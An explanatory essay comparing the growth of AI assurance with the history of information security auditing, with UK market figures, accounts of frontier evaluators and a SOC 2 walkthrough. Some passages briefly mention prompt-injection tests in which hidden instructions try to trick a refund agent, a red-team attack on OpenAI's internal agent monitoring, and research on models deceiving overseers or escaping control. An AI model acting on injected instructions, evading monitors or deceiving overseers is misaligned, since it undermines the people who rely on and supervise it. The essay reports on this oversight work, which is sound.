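# Could AI assurance and auditing grow the way information security did?

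## What AI assurance is and who provides it today

AI assurance means checking whether an AI system and the company that made it meet the company's claims or a published standard, and reporting the result to the people who rely on the system. The work ranges from an engineer spending three weeks trying to get past an AI company's internal monitoring to a consultant taking a hospital through a risk assessment of its diagnostic software.

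AI assurance is a young field, and people who write about its future often take information security as the model. Computer security began as a government specialty and became a large industry with its own standards, certificates, insurers and careers. In the foreword to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey of the UK market by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the minister compares AI assurance with a cyber security assurance industry worth nearly £4bn to the economy. Whether AI assurance can grow in the same way depends on who has a reason to pay for it, and on whether assurers can measure what matters and report it freely.

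### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions, to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the transaction, and either refunds the money or refuses. The software company that sells the agent rents the language model inside it from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The field would call the bank a deployer because it uses AI in its own operations. The bank depends on both companies and can see very little of what goes on inside either.

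The bank's staff could start by running a thousand old disputes through the agent and counting how often it reaches the same decision a human did. They could also write complaints containing hidden instructions, to find out whether a customer can trick the agent into giving a refund. Both are evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model, or a product that contains one, can do or tends to do. An evaluation might show that the agent agrees with humans 97% of the time, but someone has to decide on other grounds whether that is good enough for a bank.

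An audit starts from stated criteria. Suppose the seller claims that no refund above £500 goes out without a human's approval. An auditor reads the logs, checks who can override the rule, perhaps interviews the engineers, and reports whether the claim holds. Evaluations can supply part of the evidence, but much of the work concerns people and records. The auditor counts as a third party only if it is neither the company being audited nor that company's customer, so the bank's own checks do not qualify, however thorough.

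Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. The seller might show the bank a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers how the seller organises its AI work, so an agent from a certified company may still refund the wrong people. The bank could learn more about the agent itself from the algorithm auditing and dataset testing that the British Standards Institution sells. According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), that service examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets, and follows a separate international standard when it measures bias.

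Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial, and in Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. When DSIT published the roadmap in September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so a bank could hold a certificate from a certifier that no official body had accredited. Certificates of individual skill in AI assurance also existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

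The bank's auditor can read the seller's logs, but however closely it examines the seller, it cannot find out how the frontier developer trained the underlying model, what dangerous abilities turned up in testing, or how well the developer guards the model against theft. The seller usually cannot find these things out either.

### Two markets under one name

Checking a frontier developer is a different business from checking the bank's agent, and discussions of "the AI assurance market" often run them together.

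*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of assurance for frontier AI. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, independent outsiders get deep but secure access to a developer's confidential information. They use it to check rigorously whether what the company says about safety and security is true, and to judge whether its systems and the way it works meet the standards that apply. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse (for cyberattacks, say), unintended behaviour, the theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the developer before it reaches customers. The paper also sets out four levels of assurance and for now recommends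 only the lower two. Very few companies would ever be audited this way, but governments, investors, insurers and any bank that uses an AI agent have some interest in the results.

Deployers number in the many thousands, and they ask more narrowly whether a particular agent, with its permissions and customers, does its job lawfully and well. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, says that more companies are looking for ways to review the AI systems they use, and that more new providers are emerging to serve them. DSIT reported in 2024 that specialised assurance firms find their main customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. These industries were already used to outside checks. Most buyers wanted to protect their reputation. To get this kind of work going directly, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot in February 2025 that pairs assurance providers with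 organisations deploying generative AI.

The distinction between these markets matters for any comparison with information security, because auditing a handful of developers, however deeply, will not produce thousands of firms and tens of thousands of jobs. If AI assurance reaches that scale, most of the work will have to come from deployers. But the most serious worries, that models could help with mass-casualty attacks or escape their developers' control, mainly concern developers. One market could grow quickly while the other stalls, and an outsider would learn almost nothing about a developer's unreleased models from ten thousand certificates for customer-service agents.

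They are still connected. If a credible audit of the developer exists, the bank's auditor can rely on it and concentrate on the agent. If not, the auditor has to trust the developer's claims about everything below the seller's own code. Developers also keep adjusting their models, so the system the bank tested in March may not be the one it is running in April. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

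### Who checks the frontier developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, produces much of the published outside work on frontier developers. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR started by measuring what agents can do on a computer. It now also studies whether agents might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

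The 2026 entries in METR's *Updates* cover evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which METR ran before each model's release. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, which is closer to an audit because an outsider judges whether the evidence supports the company's written case. In October it reported on a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate attack meant to expose weaknesses. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

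METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest exercise so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The exercise was a pilot with a four-week window. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

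Other evaluators have narrower specialties. SecureBio, which works on biological risk, also evaluates for Anthropic. Apollo Research is known mainly for testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a significant amount of free model access. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, its share of a $38 million package for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in total. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donors may pay these out over several years, so the $71 million isn't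 necessarily annual income. Redwood Research is smaller and also depends on donors. It runs on a $36 million grant from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

A large consultancy can bring more money than a charity. In September 2026 Anthropic partnered with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. If they did, each would invest an average of at least $200 million a year, but half of the expected money would come from Anthropic, whose own models are being evaluated. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should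 see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

Governments do some of the testing themselves, through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bank can't send its refund agent to either one. The UK institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI and on the evaluations that developers conduct. DSIT contrasts this focus with assurance across the whole chain of companies that build and use AI. Governments also support outside evaluators; the AI Security Institute, for example, helps fund METR.

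Other organisations try to work out what a proper audit would consist of. AVERI, where Miles Brundage works, is the most ambitious of those focused on frontier AI, and *Frontier AI Auditing* is its blueprint. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Several work for organisations that could expect to supply audits or related services if the proposal caught on, although *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement. Nobody is obliged to follow the blueprint. Formal standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 come from international standards bodies and are written for organisations of every kind, with no special provision for companies training the most capable models.

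### Who serves the deployers

The bank will find a longer list of suppliers, nearly all of them commercial. DSIT divides what they sell into two groups. The first is advice, training and help with setting up procedures, and the second is technical tools for assessing AI systems. Much of this would not count as an audit under the definition above, because a consultant who helps the bank design its controls has not reached an independent conclusion about them.

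The 2024 study counted an estimated 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK:

- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things
- 84 specialised firms, with assurance as part of their core offering
- 33 in-house adopters

AI developers are the biggest group of suppliers, even though assurance is supposed to provide an outside check. DSIT's explanation is that developers can see how models are developed, while outsiders often cannot. The 524 suppliers are therefore not all independent auditors, and DSIT says in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which it attributes to the same 2024 analysis, but does not explain how that figure relates to the 524.

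Most of the specialised firms are very small. When the study came out, the trade body techUK (2024) named two that are its members, Advai and Holistic AI. A 2023 government study had found only 17 specialised firms, and DSIT takes the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the rise surely is growth, but the 2023 study covered the whole AI sector, and researchers looking specifically for assurance firms will tend to find more of them.

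Accounting and security-assessment firms have an obvious way into AI assurance. Accountants already write SOC 2 reports, which examine a service company's controls over security and related matters, and banks are used to reading them. In the British count, these firms would most naturally be among the 182 diversified ones. DSIT places 96% of the AI assurance workforce in specialised firms and AI developers, which leaves about 500 people for all the diversified firms and in-house adopters together, or two to three per firm. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the big professional-services companies had hardly started on AI assurance in 2024, and Accenture's plans for 2026 look like a real change.

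### How large the sector is

The 524 firms employed an estimated 12,572 people and generated £1.01bn of gross value added, of which the specialised firms contributed £0.36bn. Gross value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. It is always smaller than revenue, so comparing the £1.01bn with another industry's revenue would understate the relative size of AI assurance.

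DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) reports headline revenue of £14.7bn and gross value added of £9.1bn for the UK cyber security sector. Gross value added is the figure to compare with AI assurance.

| | AI assurance (DSIT, 2024) | Cyber security (DSIT, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 524 | 2,603 |
| Specialised or dedicated firms | 84 (16%) | about 1,800 (69%) |
| People | 12,572 employees | 69,600 full-time equivalents |
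| Gross value added | £1.01bn | £9.1bn |

Cyber security has about five times as many firms and people as AI assurance, and about nine times the value added. It has about twenty-one times as many specialist firms, which suggests that AI assurance is still mostly a sideline for companies that do something else.

The comparison is rough because the cyber security figures include makers of network hardware, access controls and software that protects devices, as well as consultants and assessors. A fair match for AI assurance would be the part of the cyber sector that tests and certifies other people's security, but the published totals do not separate it out. The "nearly £4bn" for cyber security assurance in the 2024 foreword also seems to cover the whole sector at an earlier date, since ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, gives £4.0bn for all of UK cyber security in 2020. Both government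 counts leave out charities and universities, so an organisation like METR would appear in neither. The British AI assurance total is therefore a very poor measure of the frontier market, where non-profits have done much of the work.

The 2024 count still seems to be the latest. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, from around mid-2026, quotes the 2024 figures.

The 2024 study projected that the sector's gross value added would reach £6.53bn by 2035. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the calculations, explains that this projection extends the growth rate of the previous five years and allows for many of the present barriers to remain. The implied rate is a little over 18% a year for eleven years. UK cyber security, an established and well-supported industry, grew at about 18% a year for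 five years, from 2020 to 2025, according to ICAEW's figures. AI assurance could sustain that pace for eleven years, but it would still be smaller in 2035 than cyber security is now. The 2025 roadmap gives a figure of £18.8bn by 2035 if barriers to widespread AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

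## How information security grew from a government specialty into an industry

The US military was the first to pay for computer security assurance, because it wanted to share computers. In the 1960s an agency with secrets could lock a machine in a vault and feed it batches of work. Newer machines then began serving many people at once through terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly moved ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted to handle those missions on the same machines used by staff without security clearances. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under Willis Ware reported that the technology of the time could not let them share a machine safely.

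For most of the 1970s, the Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid researchers and contractors to build custom secure systems. An expert panel estimated that going without them cost $100 million a year, but Project Guardian, which attempted to carry out the panel's full plan, lost its funding and ended in 1976. Near the end of the decade, Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, drove a change of strategy. The department would write criteria for secure systems, and government teams would evaluate products that computer companies were already selling. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives an insider's history of what followed. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's secure-development programme.

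### The Orange Book

The Defense Department put its new evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency in 1981. Two years later the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, commonly called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. According to Chokhani (1992), a revised edition became a formal Defense Department standard in 1985.

The book sorted products into classes. The table gives the examples officials had in mind in 1982 and the number of evaluations vendors completed, from Lipner's figures.

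| Class | Name | Expected example in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | Unevaluated products | none |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Unix and other mature commercial systems | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | A modified Honeywell system, GCOS 3 | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | Multics, as adapted for the Air Force | 6 |
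| B3 | Security Domains | The Multics that Project Guardian would have produced | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | Special high-security systems such as SCOMP | 4 |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. From B1 upward, the system labels every file and enforces the label whatever the owner wants, so a program can't copy a Secret file to a place where someone without clearance could read it. Officials called B1 "training wheels". They expected companies to pass at C2, move on to B1, and then build the B2-to-A1 systems that the military wanted.

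The published book left out the examples, so the evaluation teams had to work out for themselves what the text required. RACF, an IBM add-on that officials had named as a C2 candidate, received only a C1 in its 1984 evaluation, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that fixing this would slow the machine down too much. Vendors and evaluators argued about such questions on an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant to system security. Evaluators also began to demand design documents even for C2 products, and companies took on staff or contractors to write them, though the engineers building the products had little use for the documents.

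The process was also slow. The centre completed about five evaluations a year, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 report on computer security. Many evaluators had little experience of complex systems, and one of the centre's staff told the committee, "We don't speed things up." Computer companies took three to six years to develop and release a product, and newer technology had often replaced it by the time it received a rating. Sybase, for example, spent five years building a database to meet the B1 requirements. When the database went on sale in February 1990, the centre was still reviewing the criteria for databases, but the Air Force was using it anyway.

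Agencies that nominally needed rated products tended to buy whatever was available and did the job. The committee examined 30 government tenders from 1989 and found that only 13 required products to follow the official security standards and five had no security requirements at all. Vendors could see that they weren't losing sales by not having a rating.

In 1987 the government tried to raise demand with a directive, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that told agencies to have C2 protection within five years on multi-user systems with classified or sensitive data. It seems to have worked for products at the lower security levels. Completed evaluations rose from three in 1988 to a peak of 17 in 1994, although some were repeat evaluations of the same product. High-security products fared worse. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2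 version of a Unix-like system to a consultancy that Walker had founded. Commercial customers never came to value the labels. Lipner concludes that the costs outweighed the benefits, because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

### Common Criteria and the first commercial laboratories

The Orange Book programme accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then had to go through evaluation twice. By the end of the 1990s governments had agreed on a replacement, the Common Criteria, under which each country accepts certificates from the others.

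The move from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria also changed who paid for evaluations. Under the Orange Book, teams from government and government-funded research centres evaluated products, and vendors paid for their own paperwork. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor hires a commercial laboratory. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how this worked in America. The vendor chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated the price with it. A government body checked the laboratory's findings and issued the certificate. The certificate meant that the product met the security claims its maker had made for it, so it meant little if the maker had claimed little.

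Vendors paid for evaluations because of another purchasing rule. From July 2002, agencies could buy commercial security products for national security systems only if the products had passed an evaluation, with some exceptions. Other agencies could ask for evaluated products but didn't have to. One of the programme's five goals was to help a commercial security testing industry grow in the United States. With ten laboratories, that industry was small for a country that had been evaluating products for more than twenty years.

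Certification remained slow. A Cisco manager quoted in FCW's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006) said that it commonly took 10 to 18 months and that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. GAO found that nobody had measured whether the evaluations made products more secure. By then independent researchers were making a living by finding security flaws in commercial software, and according to Lipner evaluated products held up no better than others. In 2014 the American programme said that broad evaluation of operating systems, which the Orange Book had started with, did not improve security enough to justify its cost, though it kept narrow tests of specific features.

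### The Morris worm

Outside government, computer security had its first big public scare on 2 November 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet by exploiting bugs in common Unix software and guessing weak passwords. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they could do nothing else. Thousands of computers, a noticeable share of the then-small internet, became unusable, and the people trying to fix them had trouble reaching each other because they relied on the same network.

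Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff took reports of attacks and software flaws, helped victims, and put researchers in touch with the companies whose products needed fixing. The Defense Department was again paying, this time for an emergency service that did not audit or certify anyone.

The worm did little to create a market for security, so an equally famous AI incident might not create one for assurance. Two years later, vendors interviewed by the National Academies committee still found security hard to sell. A 1990 survey found network security systems at only 17% of Fortune 1000 sites and 10% of others. Technical staff wanted more security, but managers were reluctant to pay for it. Customers told vendors what security they would like, but vendors never heard them refuse to buy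 a product that lacked it. A company that released a more secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before buyers expected the same from every vendor. Some shops preferred not to stock security products because the subject put customers off.

Regulated organisations were an exception. One market analyst found that most sales of mainframe security add-ons were to organisations that federal or state rules required to have such controls.

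### Breach notification laws

For most companies, a stolen customer file cost little as long as nobody found out. California changed this with SB 1386, a law that took effect in 2003 and required businesses and state agencies to tell people when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal information without permission.

Joe Simitian, one of the law's sponsors, credited its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and a string of other accidents (quoted in Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*). He wanted to let consumers protect themselves and to give database owners a reason to secure their data. The law also affected businesses outside California, because the customer's home state determines which rules apply. An Oregon shop that lost Californians' records had to notify them. Eight more states had similar laws in force by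 the end of 2005, another 19 followed in 2006, and all fifty had one by 2018.

Because states passed breach laws at different times, researchers could compare them. Romanosky and colleagues collected identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all fifty states for 2002 to 2009, in six-month blocks. They estimated how complaints changed in a state once it had a law, compared with states that did not have one yet. They controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud, and related laws such as those that let people freeze their credit reports. They found that a breach law cut identity theft by 6.1% on average, which they attribute to fewer thefts that start with a data breach.

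In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated reduction in identity theft from breach notification laws is 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small. The reduction was worth about $87 million a year, counting only thefts that victims reported. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. Many people also ignored the notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

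This doesn't settle whether companies improved their security. Complaints could fall because some consumers froze their credit, with no change at all inside the companies. Later studies disagree:

- Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in misuse of the data.
- *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant fall in breaches. Companies under these laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.
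- Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, separated the laws by what they required. Basic notification cut identity theft reports by only about 3% to 5%, while a duty to tell state regulators cut them by about 10%.

Romanosky and colleagues point out that companies report more breaches once a law requires them to, which is a problem for anyone counting breaches. Kesari avoids this problem by using identity theft reports, and the result suggests that companies worry more about a regulator than about their customers.

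Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, followed revenue at 302 stores of an American retailer for 20 weeks around the announcement of a large breach and found no decline. The study covers only one retailer, but it adds to the evidence against the theory that shoppers punish careless companies. The breaches did cost money in other ways. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and the retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach disclosed in 2007, though its profits were growing strongly a year later. Executives now had figures to put into a budget request, and insurers had a new loss to cover. But companies usually paid outsiders to check their security only when someone they depended on asked for it.

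### Accountants and card companies start asking

Two groups started asking about information security at about the same time. The first was financial auditors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers of listed companies to report on the controls behind their financial statements, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay on AI assurance, observes that audit professions have usually developed over decades and after crises.

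Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because it was worried about fraud, and the act has no specific provisions on hackers. But large companies keep their accounts on computers, and if any programmer can change a sales figure in the database without leaving a trace, the auditor can't rely on it. Auditors therefore had to check who could log in, who approved changes to software, and whether the company kept records of both. Listed companies had to pay for this work, and accounting firms built up teams that knew how to examine IT controls.

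The card companies did more to bring assessment to ordinary businesses. Each of the big networks had its own security programme until December 2004, when they combined their rules in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A shop can take cards only through a bank that belongs to the networks. The networks' rules make that bank responsible for its merchants' compliance, and the bank's contract with the shop requires the shop to comply. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, typically from an assessor the card industry has approved. Small merchants mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and many also need an approved company to scan their systems from outside.

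A merchant that ignores the standard risks fines and eventually losing the ability to take cards, which most shops could not survive. The card networks needed no legislation to impose these rules. They bore the cost of fraud, could cut off anyone who refused, and could make merchants pay the assessors.

This market drew on some of the military's early investment. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most of the payments industry's security certification standards to the Ware Report of 1970.

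### From BS 7799 to ISO/IEC 27001

PCI DSS covers card data. Companies that held other sensitive information for their customers needed a more general way to show that they could be trusted, and the most widely used one outside the United States began as a British standard, BS 7799. The British Standards Institution published it in 1995, based on a code of practice that government and large companies had put together. A code of practice only gives advice, which leaves a certifier with nothing definite to check. In 1998 the institution added a second part that set requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the advice in 2000 and turned the requirements into ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

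Unlike the Orange Book, which graded products, ISO/IEC 27001 applies to the way an organisation manages security, so a certificate can remain valid when the organisation's software changes. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include. It lists the risks to the information there, decides what to do about each, and records in a "statement of applicability" which of the standard's controls it uses and why it has left out the rest. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, then checks, on site or remotely, whether people follow them. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2025) gives the usual timetable, in which a certificate runs for three years with a smaller surveillance audit every year.

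The certificate itself is short. The one Bureau Veritas issued to IBM gives the company's name, the standard, the dated version of IBM's statement of applicability and, in one sentence, the activities covered. It also states that an audit found that IBM's management system met the standard. A customer can't tell from it which risks IBM decided to accept.

ISO writes the ISO 27001 standard but certifies nobody, and the standard does not require certification. According to ISO (2009), organisations seek it because they think independent confirmation adds value. At the end of 2008 there were at least 9,246 certificates in 82 countries. Service providers held 94% of them, which is consistent with most holders wanting to reassure business customers. The count reached 33,290 in 2016, according to ISO (2017). Bright Defense's *ISO 27001: What Changed in 2026?* (2026) gives 96,709 certificates for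 2024, covering 179,877 sites. ISO changed its counting method that year, so the increase since 2016 is approximate. From 2008 to 2024, the number of certificates grew by about 16% a year.

### What happens in a SOC 2 examination

American companies more often ask for a SOC 2 report, which grew out of audits of payroll firms. When a company hires a payroll firm, its financial auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's figures are reliable. Under SAS 70, an American auditing standard from 1992, a payroll firm with five hundred customers could hire one auditor to write a report for all the customers' auditors, instead of having each of them visit.

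Data centres and software companies then started showing customers SAS 70 reports as evidence of good security. SAS 70 was a standard for financial reporting, and it let each company choose the objectives that the auditor would test, so two reports might have almost nothing in common. Around 2011 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, introduced separate reports for the two purposes. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial statements. SOC 2 reports cover security, which the auditor tests against published criteria. A company can also choose to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

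Suppose the company that sells the refund agent in the earlier example has never had a SOC 2 report, and the bank won't sign without one. The seller first limits the report to the refund product and the security criteria, leaving out an older product that the bank doesn't use. It then writes a description of the system and lists its controls. One control is that when an employee leaves, the company closes the person's accounts within one working day.

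The seller hires an accounting firm and chooses between two types of report. For a Type 1, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The bank wants a Type 2, so the seller has to run its controls and keep the evidence for at least half a year before it has a report to show the bank.

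To test the control on departing staff, the auditor gets a list from the personnel department of the 30 people who left during the period, picks ten, and compares their last day with the date each account closed. Nine accounts closed on time, but the tenth person kept access to the customer database for eleven days after leaving. The auditor records this as an exception, asks whether anyone used the account, and looks for other controls that would have caught the problem. The auditor then runs similar tests on software changes, backups, security alerts and the other controls on the list.

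The auditor then gives an opinion. The opinion can still be clean if the exceptions are minor, but the auditor qualifies it if they mean the seller failed to meet a criterion. The report contains the opinion, a statement by the seller's managers, the system description, and every test with its result. The seller normally shares the report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

A careful reader at the bank will read the exceptions first, and should also check the list of things customers must do themselves, such as telling the seller when a bank employee leaves. Another section lists the suppliers whose controls the auditor did not test, which here would probably include the cloud company that hosts the product and the frontier developer whose model runs inside it.

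One bank's request spreads through the seller's suppliers. The SOC 2 criteria cover how a company manages the risks from its suppliers, so the seller needs evidence about them to show its auditor. It asks its cloud company for a report and gets one the same day, because thousands of customers have asked before. It also asks the 15-person firm that answers its support calls. That firm has never heard of SOC 2 and now has to find an accountant or lose the contract. Soon it will be asking its own software suppliers for reports too.

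The bank has not paid directly for any of these examinations. The seller pays because the bank's contract is worth more than the auditor's fee, and it can show the same report to every other bank. Competitors without a report then look worse. In this way, a few hundred large buyers can create demand for audits among many thousands of suppliers, even if most of those suppliers would never have thought of paying for one.

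### How long it took, and where the money goes

The Orange Book came 13 years after the Ware Report, and California's breach law came 20 years after that. Later standards spread faster, but still slowly. Thirteen years after BS 7799 appeared, fewer than 10,000 organisations worldwide could have held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. AI assurance has a head start because certification bodies, accreditation services and purchasing departments that ask for reports already exist. In security, the slow part was finding someone with both a reason to demand an assessment and the power to insist on one.

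The industry that eventually grew up is very large. Software Strategies Blog, citing a September 2026 forecast by the research firm Gartner, puts worldwide spending on information security at $247.5 billion this year and $372.8 billion in 2030. Very little of this seems to go to audit. An earlier forecast, from Gartner (2025), divided spending for 2026 as follows:

- security software: $121.2 billion
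- security services: $92.8 billion
- network security: $25.8 billion

Software and network security are products, and together they make up about 61% of the total. Spending on audit firms would fall under services, but most of that category is other work. Gartner (2026) describes it as consulting, professional and managed services, and links its growth in Australia to companies that can't hire enough security staff and pay outsiders to run their defences instead. None of the three categories covers the wages companies pay their own security teams.

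Gartner's headline figures don't show audit separately, but its share can be roughly estimated. If each of the 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates brought its certifier an assumed $20,000 a year, the total would be about $1.9 billion, or less than 1% of this year's security spending. SOC 2 reports, card-industry assessments and other audits would add to that, but they would have to bring in nearly twelve times as much as the certificates for audit to reach a tenth of the total. An AI assurance industry made up only of auditors and certifiers could therefore follow information security's path and still be tiny compared with the whole security industry. To approach that size, it would have to include the companies that sell AI monitoring and control tools, and the people who operate those tools every day.

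## Four views of where AI assurance is heading

Card companies, financial auditors and large customers made outside security checks normal. People who write about AI assurance disagree mostly about who will make such checks normal for AI. Some expect customers, investors and insurers to do it, and others think only the law can. A third group expects AI audits to stay rare or become mere paperwork. A fourth would give the audits to government examiners like those who work inside large banks.

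Hardly anyone holds just one of these views. Miles Brundage, who makes the best-known case for private demand, also thinks regulation could lead to audits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made arguments that support three of the four.

### Buyers, investors and insurers will demand audits

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports his complaint that AI companies write their own rules because nobody forces them to let outside experts check their work. He went on to found AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits and works on standards for them but does not conduct them. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to do the auditing.

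He thinks several groups could make AI companies hire those auditors. One is large companies that buy AI, such as the bank with its refund agent. If the model misbehaves, the bank loses money and perhaps customers, and it cannot examine the model itself. Insurers have a similar problem. A company that depends on AI may want business continuity insurance, which pays out when its operations stop, and the insurer could refuse to cover it without an audit. Insurers could also ask for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google when those companies want insurance.

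Investors put billions of dollars into AI developers and may want to know what could go wrong. Once a developer sells shares to the public, its shareholders can also sue. If an AI disaster lowered its share price, a company that had never hired an auditor would struggle to defend itself against shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission. When Brundage made this point in January 2026, the leading developers were still private or part of larger companies. Anthropic went public in November, the Associated Press reported, so at least one of them now faces the risk of such a lawsuit.

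Put as an argument, the case for private demand runs roughly like this:

1. Companies that buy, fund or insure frontier AI could lose a lot of money if it fails, and they can't inspect it themselves.
2. A good audit would tell them enough about the danger to be worth paying for.
3. AI developers need their business, so they can get audits by refusing to buy, invest or insure without them.
4. Developers will therefore hire auditors even where no law makes them.

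The outcome depends mostly on whether buyers would really refuse AI products that haven't been adequately audited. Around 1990, computer companies' customers said they wanted better security and then bought products without it. The best AI models come from only a few developers, so a bank that insisted on a deep audit might have to do without a good model while its competitors used one. The bank could more easily press the seller of the refund agent for an audit, because it can find another seller.

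Some people in the field have already seen this kind of pressure work. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who assess AI, write standards for it or train assessors. One was from a multinational consulting firm that had asked a company to get certified. The company found the process very demanding, but afterwards it could also work with many of the consulting firm's competitors. SOC 2 reports spread in much the same way. Another interviewee said that audited AI performs better, which would give companies a reason to pay for audits even if no customer asked for them.

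The AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, is trying to combine several of these pressures. It writes its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and has donated to AVERI. Brundage says the insurer sees audits as a way to check whether companies follow its standards. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the insurer now has a joint offering with the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' body behind SOC 2. Customers get a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly technical tests of the agent.

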